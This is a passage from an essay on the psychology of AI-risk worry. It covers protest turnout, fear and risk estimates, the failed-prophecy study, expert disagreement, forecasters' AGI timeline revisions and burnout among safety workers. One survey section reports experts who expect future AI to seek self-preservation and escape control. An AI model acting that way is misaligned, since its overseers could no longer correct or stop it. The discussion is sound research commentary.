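People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks, as expected, but they also gave more support to extreme action against them, which puzzled the researchers. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people find global threats easier to bear if they expect a utopia afterwards and think they have a role in bringing it about. This explains their tolerance of the risks better than their support for extreme action such as martial law.

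The finding about nearness seems to contradict economic theory. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who believe the risk of extinction is higher become more impatient, as the savers with a yearly risk did, and so invest less in preventing extinction, which makes it more likely.

Both could be right, because the theory matters most for slow remedies. At a yearly risk of 6.7 percent, a research program that produces results in thirty years loses seven-eighths of its value, while an emergency treaty signed this year loses almost none. People who think the end is near should therefore prefer fast, drastic measures, the kind Billet's team asked about.

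The survey can't show that these beliefs cause anything, although the results held after the researchers adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. Agreeing on a form that the government should spend more also takes little effort, so the respondents may have been as inactive as the supporters of the freeze.

### Who joins campaigns about AI

If the nuclear studies are a guide, campaigns about AI will probably have many more supporters than members, and persuading people that the danger is greater probably won't be enough to get them to take part. Recruits will probably come mainly from people who are already active in politics, and interest will probably rise with news coverage and then fade.

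The difference between support and participation is at least as large as it was in the 1980s. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a March Ipsos poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66 percent wanted AI development to slow down. On October 20, activists held a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI. About two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

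Protests in London have been larger and are growing. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march on February 28, which it called the largest protest held specifically about AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the same crowd in the thousands, but PauseAI helped organize the march and had no reason to undercount. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on November 21 and hundreds at a march led by Extinction Rebellion two weeks later. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports only that hundreds marched in November.

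*One Year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which the protests double in size every seven months until a million people march through Westminster. At that rate, a protest of 300 people in February would have grown to about 720 by late November, so the real growth may have been faster. But growing from 1,000 people to a million takes ten doublings, or nearly six years. One reader objected that on some forecasts AI would surpass top human experts by early 2029, when the marches would have reached only about 10,000 people. Few movements keep doubling for that long, because the easiest people to recruit join first.

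Many participants come through other causes, as activists did in the 1980s. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and a nurses' union. Some protesters in San Francisco carried signs about the water that data centers use. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that at the February march in London, PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, while other speakers, including one who had beaten Apple in court over its App Store prices, had different complaints.

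Fear of extinction brings some people out to protest. A 33-year-old man at the November march told Anadolu that he was there because of existential risk, and that he knew it sounded like science fiction. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes a Berkeley statistics professor who came straight from his son's birthday party and was visibly moved as he spoke about his children perhaps having no future. According to the same account, many people who think AI could kill everyone shut out their feelings or joke about it. These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers about why they came.

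In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 members of the American public sets of four short messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

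The researchers say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with their own experience. The third explanation fits the nuclear evidence, since activists had unusually concrete images of war. But political efficacy could also explain the result. It is much easier for a parent to imagine a law that keeps chatbots away from children than to say what a petition would do about superintelligence. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to give some people a message about extinction with a specific remedy and others the same message without one.

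The test also forced people to rank the messages, so the lowest-ranked theme could still motivate some of them. It recorded people's predictions of what they would do, not actual signatures. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and they thought it was up to them to retrain. They resemble the survivalists of the 1980s, who prepared to survive a disaster they didn't expect to prevent. Retraining can't protect anyone from extinction, so the few people who take that risk seriously can do little except try to stop it.

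Whether people try to prevent an AI catastrophe will depend on whether they think it can be stopped. Because humans are building AI, such a catastrophe should seem more preventable than a divine judgment. But someone who believes that competition between companies and countries makes the outcome inevitable is much like a survivalist who blames historical forces. She may put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent and still see no point in marching. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys that 89 people completed before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and their estimate doesn't show how many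 of them would join a campaign.

PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a movement has to be organized before a sudden opportunity arrives, because there won't be time to organize it afterwards. The group is asking for donations, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the response to *The Day After* supports it. Interest in nuclear war faded within weeks of the broadcast, so an antinuclear group with a specific request for its callers had perhaps until Christmas to make it.

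## How fear and urgency affect judgment

Researchers who studied fear of nuclear war recorded what people expected and felt, but rarely tested how well people reasoned. The closest thing to a test is in Lytle and Karl's surveys, where people's estimates fit poorly with how long they had left to live. Nobody seems to have checked whether frightened people judged the danger less accurately than calm people. Most of the evidence on that question comes from experiments on emotion, a study of a failed prophecy, and research on people who make forecasts about AI.

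### What good judgment would look like

Someone with good judgment gives calibrated probabilities, changes them when new evidence arrives, and treats opposing arguments fairly. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the things she calls 70 percent likely actually happen. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability she gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If she said 80 percent, she scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. A lower average over many questions is better.

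Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction this way, because no one would survive to grade it if it came true. Any record of past forecasts will therefore make people who expected extinction look too pessimistic. We can only grade their predictions about other things, such as how fast AI will improve, and hope that skill at those carries over to predicting extinction.

Bayes' rule is the standard for how much new evidence should change a person's mind. The person's earlier odds that a danger is real are multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 0.1 percent. Both read about an incident that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The researcher should move to 33 percent and the skeptic to 0.2 percent. These correct updates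 leave them further apart in percentage points than before, so people who still disagree after seeing the same evidence may both be reasonable.

Fairness is harder to measure. One test would be to have people write out the other side's case and let the other side grade it.

### Does fear inflate estimates?

Critics often argue that people who expect an AI catastrophe overestimate the risk because they are afraid, and fear makes dangers look more likely. They add that these people mostly talk to others who are just as afraid, so nobody corrects them.

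People who expect an AI catastrophe may not be afraid of it. Many adults in the 1980s thought nuclear war was quite possible but seldom worried about it, so a high estimate of risk is poor evidence of fear. Some people who expect an AI catastrophe are plainly frightened, but nobody seems to have measured how frightened AI forecasters or safety researchers are as a group.

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that fear raises estimates of risk. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought that two unpleasant emotions could push judgment in opposite directions. In *Beyond Valence* (2000), they linked a tendency toward fear or anger to how people assess risks. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer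 to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The explanation is that anger tends to come with a sense of certainty and control, which fear lacks.

Lerner and Keltner found this pattern both in people who were already fearful or angry and in people they made fearful or angry for the experiment. The second result shows that fear can cause higher risk estimates, not just accompany them.

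*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* describes a nationally representative study of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

Although anger can make people optimistic, angry people also give higher probabilities to bad events that match their mood (*Context explains divergent effects of anger on risk taking*). So an activist who is furious with AI companies might overestimate the chance that one of them will do something reckless.

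Fear could explain why one worried person gives a higher estimate than another, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the worried and the skeptical. If fear doubled the odds that people give (an invented figure), a calm estimate of 10 percent would become 18 percent, and 40 percent would become 57 percent. Those are serious errors, but fear would have to multiply the odds by 250 to turn the skeptic's 0.1 percent into the worried researcher's 20 percent.

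Fear can also result from a person's estimate of the risk. A woman who finds a lump may be calm until her doctor says it is probably cancer, and her fear is then no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The link between expecting a nuclear war and feeling distressed about it would appear whichever came first. To find out which comes first with AI, researchers would have to ask people who forecast its risks about their feelings and their estimates every few months and see which tends to change first.

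According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their own worldview and dislike anyone who criticizes it. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticized it than students who had not. If the theory is right, people who think about extinction all day should be especially bad at listening to skeptics.

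*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated that experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and did not reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect returned when they excluded laboratories that had recruited too few people. Because the finding depends on which laboratories are counted, it is too unreliable to support a claim about how people who fear AI treat their critics.

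### Like-minded company

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up leaning further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarization. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, warned fellow psychologists who were active on nuclear issues about a related problem, false consensus. She added that it was dangerous to insist that people should treat nuclear war differently from other political issues.

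Overestimating how many people share a fear can lead to overestimating the danger. A psychologist who assumes that every informed person shares her fear has to explain why so many people seem calm. If she decides that they are numb or ignorant, she has no reason to ask whether they know something she doesn't.

There is some direct evidence that the people around forecasters influence their AI predictions. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes how and why two members changed their forecasts. In mid-2024, Eli Lifland moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2038 to 2035. The group defines AGI as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.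 Lifland attributes the change at least partly to having spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

That may be bias, or he may have learned something from them. In 2021 he had corrected for such influence because he thought people drawn to AI safety tend to expect AGI early. His median estimate was then 2060. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests, so the people whose views he had discounted were probably closer to the truth.

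Members of such groups also disagree with each other in public. Many people had expected very rapid AI progress in 2025. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that AI was improving perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate on one measure of software work, but without any very large jumps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, talked with Greenblatt, recommended his analysis and gave a median forecast of late 2029, up from 2028 in April. So like-minded people can also correct each other, at least when some of them check the numbers.

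### Deciding in a hurry

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon may also feel there is no time to think. In *Decision Making Under Stress*, Keinan (1987) gave 101 students problems to solve on a computer, with no time limit, and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Students who searched less systematically also tended to get more answers wrong.

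Time pressure has a different effect. When Breznitz and Hasida Ben Zur had people choose between gambles, those with only a few seconds to decide took fewer risks and spent more of their time looking at what they could lose. This focus on losses could make a hurried person more alarmed about AI, although choosing a gamble in eight seconds is very different from spending months on a forecast.

In a recent example of hurried forecasting, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's timelines on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, and that their modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. Despite the hurry, they compared several forecasting methods and asked readers to point out mistakes.

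Publishing early is reasonable if researchers are right that time is short. When a government has to decide something within months, a careful study that takes a year comes too late to inform the decision. But the same reasoning would excuse haste in anyone who wrongly believed that time was short. One solution is to publish early and have someone who doubts the conclusion check the work afterwards.

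### Reasons to underestimate the danger

Emotion can also lead people to underestimate danger. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, underestimated their own risk. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company would have a financial reason to avoid concluding that the company should stop, and one with small children would find that conclusion painful. A safety researcher has the opposite incentive, because her salary depends on the danger being real.

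Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A driver may believe his brakes are failing because he is anxious, and they may still be failing. If you can inspect the brakes, his temperament is irrelevant. But most people can't evaluate the technical arguments about AI and have to rely on experts. They should ask whether an expert, optimistic or pessimistic, would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence.

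*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* shows how feelings can make a catastrophe seem smaller. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked 2,957 Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States would probably win. Participants could continue the war or end it sooner and save American troops by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The researchers randomly varied how many troops were at risk and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

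Support for the bomb rose with the number of troops it would save. But support was only slightly lower when the strike would kill twenty times as many Iranians, at 27.6 percent compared with 31.6 percent for the smaller strike. The researchers attribute this partly to people becoming numb to large numbers of deaths. Numbing can't be the whole explanation, because many participants said they rejected nuclear weapons on principle, and people who do so will give the same answer whatever the toll.

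Everyone then chose again from the same three options, the smaller strike, the larger strike and the ground war. Of those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32 percent chose to use a bomb, compared with 40 percent of those who had first considered the larger one. With almost 1,500 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. One participant in the second group described killing 100,000 people instead of 2 million as "kind of like a bargain".

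The experiment measured which actions people would support, not how likely they thought a war was, so it can't show whether people misjudge that likelihood. But it suggests that people who think about extinction every day may see almost any emergency measure as moderate compared with the death of everyone, including measures they would reject if they considered them alone. Slovic and his colleagues recommend that leaders who might use nuclear weapons always have non-nuclear options in front of them, time to deliberate, and advisers with a duty to disagree.

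### When a predicted disaster doesn't come

A harsher criticism of people who expect catastrophe is that even a failed prediction won't change their minds. This criticism draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

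Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, her followers had avoided publicity until then, but now they telephoned reporters with the news. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who had given up so much couldn't bear to admit a mistake, so they looked for converts to reassure themselves. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

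In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting eagerly for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent out announcements, which a UFO magazine printed in September and October. In notes from December 18, Riecken, one of the psychologists, described "a great deal of proselytizing".

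The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists counted this as part of a quiet period. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive the first time they were expected, she spent an hour and a half with an airman, and the psychologists presented this as an example of how her followers sought converts.

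The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she despaired. He then returned and said his doubts were gone, and she wrote the message that became the book's main evidence. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

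Afterwards the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, but Kelly found no defense of the prophecy in the twenty-four volumes that her later followers compiled.

Kelly has strong evidence against the claim that failure made the group start recruiting, but weaker evidence on whether belief survived. Instead of saying that she had been wrong, Martin said that she had never quite meant the prediction, which someone might say to avoid admitting a mistake. She and the Laugheads seem to have dropped the prediction but kept the worldview that produced it, since they continued to believe in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened despite the failure, and that the study's flaws undermine the theory of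 cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks.

Other groups have mostly not become more zealous either. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that didn't turn to recruiting and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Research on Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Scholars may have thought otherwise because groups that survive are easier to find. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of groups that survived, but Kelly found that two had fallen apart at once and a third had lost many members.

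Most people who fear AI give probabilities instead of a fixed date, so a year without a catastrophe can't prove them wrong the way December 21 proved Martin wrong. But it should still lower their estimate somewhat. A warning sign is abandoning a failed forecast without asking what the failure implies about the reasoning behind it.

### Why AI experts disagree

If high estimates came from fear and the company people keep, better information might bring people's estimates closer together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" and thought that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in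 the second saw future AI as an agent that would want to preserve itself and might escape control.

People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew fairly well what scalable oversight is (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

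That is possible, but Fiske warned against this kind of conclusion because it lets worried people assume that skeptics would agree if they read more. People also read about what already worries them. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense can rarely explain what a rising sign is, and learning wouldn't change her mind. The links were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, explained only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

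Field also tested whether arguments changed people's minds. Participants read one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their views barely moved, and the small shift toward concern could have been chance. Field thinks people may have been defensive. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts also shouldn't change their minds much after five minutes of reading. Some participants raised substantive objections, including one who complained that the passage extended a trend line without giving any reason to think the trend would last.

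The survey offers only slight evidence that jobs shape opinions. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 3.6 in industry, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers. But people who already thought the risks were serious are more likely to have chosen safety work. The safety researchers' averages also probably come from seven people, since they all look like totals divided by seven, and Field had recruited most of these people through a fellowship on AI safety. Industry workers were also the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work wastes time, which we would not expect if their employers' interests determined their views.

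In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) much more than five minutes to debate the risks to humanity and try to persuade each other. Their views hardly converged. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

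After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much toward the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer. One of the best was expected to narrow a gap of twenty percentage points by only about one. Yet the skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. Fear doesn't seem to explain that disagreement, although nobody measured how afraid they were.

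### Forecasts revised in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published past forecasts that show how two worried people changed their minds about when AGI would arrive. The table gives the year by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
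| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Both moved their dates later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median later by two years, partly because the group had corrected its model.

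Some of this delay would have happened without new evidence. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, her median forecast stays the same number of years away, so it moves one year later each year. But Kokotajlo's median moved almost three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, so he must have been responding to evidence as well.

The forecasts reversed direction in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both forecasters' median dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and wrote that better modeling had made them somewhat more confident.

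Less than three months later, a report by the AI evaluator METR surprised them. They calculated from it that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 at one leading company. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. In this case, the people most often accused of exaggerating had underestimated how soon AI would speed up its own progress this much.

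The record is good evidence that worried people can revise a forecast in a reassuring direction. It is less clear whether they revised by the right amount. A forecaster who can predict that her estimate will move earlier next month should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should have no obvious pattern. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been about one in sixteen. He may have reacted too slowly, or he may just have been surprised repeatedly.

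The November revision raises the opposite concern, because it depended heavily on one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts in response to the report. Twenty forecasters shortening their timelines after reading the same report would be much weaker evidence than twenty independent findings, because an error in the report would mislead them all.

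Revising a forecast in both directions doesn't make it accurate, since someone who overreacts to every headline will do the same. To measure accuracy, we need many predictions with known outcomes, and there are still few. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, in which he expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge.

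These forecasts are also mostly about when powerful AI will arrive, and being right about that doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill everyone. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

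## Burnout among people who work to prevent catastrophe

Safety researchers, forecasters and full-time campaigners have to think about a possible catastrophe at work, often for years, even after it leaves the news and most people stop thinking about it. In a 2026 survey of people working on AI safety and other large problems, 59 percent reported burnout. That figure is hard to interpret because the survey did not define burnout strictly or include a comparison group. Studies of peace activists have mostly examined why people joined or stayed, and provide little evidence of how many burned out.

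### What burnout is

The psychologist Christina Maslach, who developed the best-known questionnaire on burnout, divides it into exhaustion, cynical detachment from the work and the people it involves, and a feeling of achieving nothing. All three come from work, which is the main difference between burnout and other kinds of distress.

Burnout is different from anxiety, depression and grief, although one person can have all four. Imagine four women who campaigned against nuclear weapons in 1984. The first is anxious and lies awake listening for sirens. The second has lost interest in everything, including her garden and her friends, and is probably depressed. The third is grieving, and cries over the grandchildren she no longer expects to have. The fourth is burned out. She sleeps well and loves her garden, but she dreads going to the office, can't stand the volunteers and thinks the newsletter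 she edits changes nothing.

Burnout usually comes from ordinary working conditions, such as too much work, too little control over it, too little reward, and pressure to act against one's values. People who try to prevent a catastrophe are especially exposed to the last three. A nurse sees some of her patients recover, but when a year passes without nuclear war, a campaigner can't tell whether she helped. A safety researcher may find a serious flaw in an AI system and have no say in whether the company releases it.

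Conflicts over values can also be unusually bitter. Luisa Rodriguez, hosting a podcast published in July 2026 by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, said that people who worry about AI disagree about whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. Someone who takes such a job may find that a close friend thinks she is helping to end the world.

### Unlimited work and a deadline

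High stakes can make rest feel wrong. One person in the 2026 survey wrote that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

Simple arithmetic can lead someone to this feeling. The imaginary campaigner who lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average. If that takes her a working year of 2,000 hours, each hour saves 0.4 lives, and an evening of board games seems to mean that somebody dies. But she would be wrong to assume that an extra hour at ten at night would achieve as much as an average hour, and that she would work just as well the next day without the evening off.

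Spencer Greenberg, who ran the survey and was Rodriguez's guest, argues that alternating between frantic work and collapse is a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results. He compares it to running at top speed for a whole race. His argument is harder to apply when there is a deadline, because runners do sprint at the end of a race.

Suppose a researcher can work 40 hours a week indefinitely, or 60 hours a week until she burns out and has to stop. If she expects the future of AI to be settled in three years, she will get more done at the faster pace as long as she can keep it up for more than two. If she expects it to take ten years, she would have to keep it up for almost seven. (This favors the faster pace by assuming that her sixtieth hour each week is as useful as her first.) People who expect a catastrophe soon therefore have a better reason to overwork than other people.

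People who plan a sprint around a forecast also have to be right about the date. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months. Someone who had planned a three-year sprint around the first date would have found within a year that she might have to keep going for almost five more years.

### What studies of peace activists could show

The antinuclear activists in Fiske's review were sometimes angrier and more worried than other people, but less hopeless. Five of the six studies she cites for this were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of citations suggests. The activists don't sound burned out, but most of them didn't campaign full-time and had little chance to wear themselves out.

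In *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (1985), Darland compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 other people, most of them students in a course on social movements. The activists thought nuclear war more likely and more destructive, and reacted to the idea more emotionally. Darland did not measure exhaustion or cynicism. She was involved in the movement herself, and in her acknowledgments she thanked fellow members for helping her cope with her dread of nuclear war.

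Other researchers asked what kept activists going. In 1965, Jerome Frank and Earl Nash published a preliminary study of what led people to take up peace work and what sustained them in it. For *Persistent Pacifism* (1998), Wehr and Downton interviewed thirty long-term peace activists. They concluded that seeing oneself as an activist and making peace work part of everyday life helped people stay in the movement.

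That sounds like the opposite of the usual advice to prevent burnout by keeping work and life apart. A volunteer who fits peace work around her job and family may be less at risk than someone who does nothing else. Or many people who quit may also have made activism part of their identity and everyday life, and it wore them out. Interviews with people who stayed can't show which is true.

Any study that covers only current activists will undercount burnout, because it misses the people who burned out and left. Suppose 100 people join a campaign, 40 burn out and leave, and 12 of the remaining 60 are burned out when a researcher surveys them. She will find burnout in 20 percent of the activists, although 52 percent of those who joined have burned out. Mary Gomes's later interviews with peace activists covered the stresses of the work as well as its rewards, but if everyone she interviewed was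 still active, they also missed the people who had left. To measure burnout properly, a researcher would have to enroll people at their first meeting and follow up with all of them two years later, including those who had left.

### Where the 2026 figures come from

Clearer Thinking, which Greenberg founded and which publishes psychological tools, ran the survey. It posted an invitation on a web forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. The anonymous survey took 5 to 15 minutes. It covered people working on climate change, animal welfare and global health as well as AI safety, and the published results don't separate these groups.

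Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. The written summary of the podcast by Rodriguez (2026) gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

Respondents read a list of problems and ticked the ones they had experienced. The median respondent ticked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68 percent, followed by imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's job) at 60 percent, burnout at 59, guilt at 56 and anxiety or worry at 54. Just over half said these problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving because of them. Yet very few appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

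The invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had struggled had more reason to take part. If people who had burned out were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of 42 percent would appear as 59 percent. The survey could also have undercounted burnout. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left this kind of work, but someone who quit two years ago may no longer read the forum.

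The word "burnout" is also ambiguous. Greenberg said it could mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function, and he described the 59 percent as having "some experience" of it. That could include someone who burned out for a few months in 2021 and then recovered. Maslach's questionnaire would have separated exhaustion from cynicism and allowed comparison with results for teachers or doctors.

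As with the teenagers who ranked their worries in the 1980s, offering a list probably raised the numbers. On the list, 22 percent of respondents ticked fear of death, but only about 9 percent mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. Loneliness and relationship problems drew 32 and 28 percent on the list, compared with about 13 percent for the two combined in people's own words.

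The survey is good evidence that dozens of people in this line of work are struggling. It can't show how common burnout is in AI safety, or whether it is more common there than in other demanding jobs.

### The subject or the job?

In an online discussion of the survey, Zsolt Kelly-Bene argued that much of the strain might come from long hours, competition and uncertain careers rather than from thinking about extinction. He added that people in AI safety might prefer to blame the subject because that explanation is flattering. To support his argument, he used an AI model to find comparable figures for early-career academics.

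| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% had difficulty | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their five main concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Depression | 29% reported depression or hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
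| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. A PhD student with clinically significant symptoms of depression might not tick a box marked "depression", and many people who aren't ill do tick it. Still, the figures are close enough to make it doubtful that AI safety is an exceptional case.

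One reader drew the opposite conclusion. Academia is notorious for low pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money, so if people in both fields are equally distressed, the subject of AI safety must itself be adding to the distress.

Kelly-Bene replied that many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs either. He cited an estimate that AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, and a projection that training programs would offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time. Of 18 people from one well-known program, three were unemployed five months after their extended fellowships ended, and only about three worked at established organizations. Some of these researchers have to look for a new position every few months, while a postdoc may have to look every two years.

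Kelly-Bene has the stronger argument, although 18 people is a very small group. The survey results also support him. Hopelessness and fear of death, the problems most closely tied to catastrophe, were among the less common ones, while the most common were problems that young lawyers also face.

Guilt is harder to explain this way. Lawyers also feel guilty about unfinished work, but few believe that taking a weekend off could lead to deaths. The field's social life may also make it harder to stop thinking about work. In the San Francisco Bay Area, someone can discuss AI risk with colleagues at lunch, housemates at dinner and friends at a party on Saturday. So the job probably causes most of the strain, and the subject makes it harder to escape.

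To check this, researchers could give Maslach's questionnaire to safety researchers and to other machine-learning researchers of the same age, with similar hours and contracts. If burnout were equally common in both groups, the subject of the safety researchers' work probably wouldn't be the main cause. They could also compare burnout among safety researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and those who put it at 50 percent.

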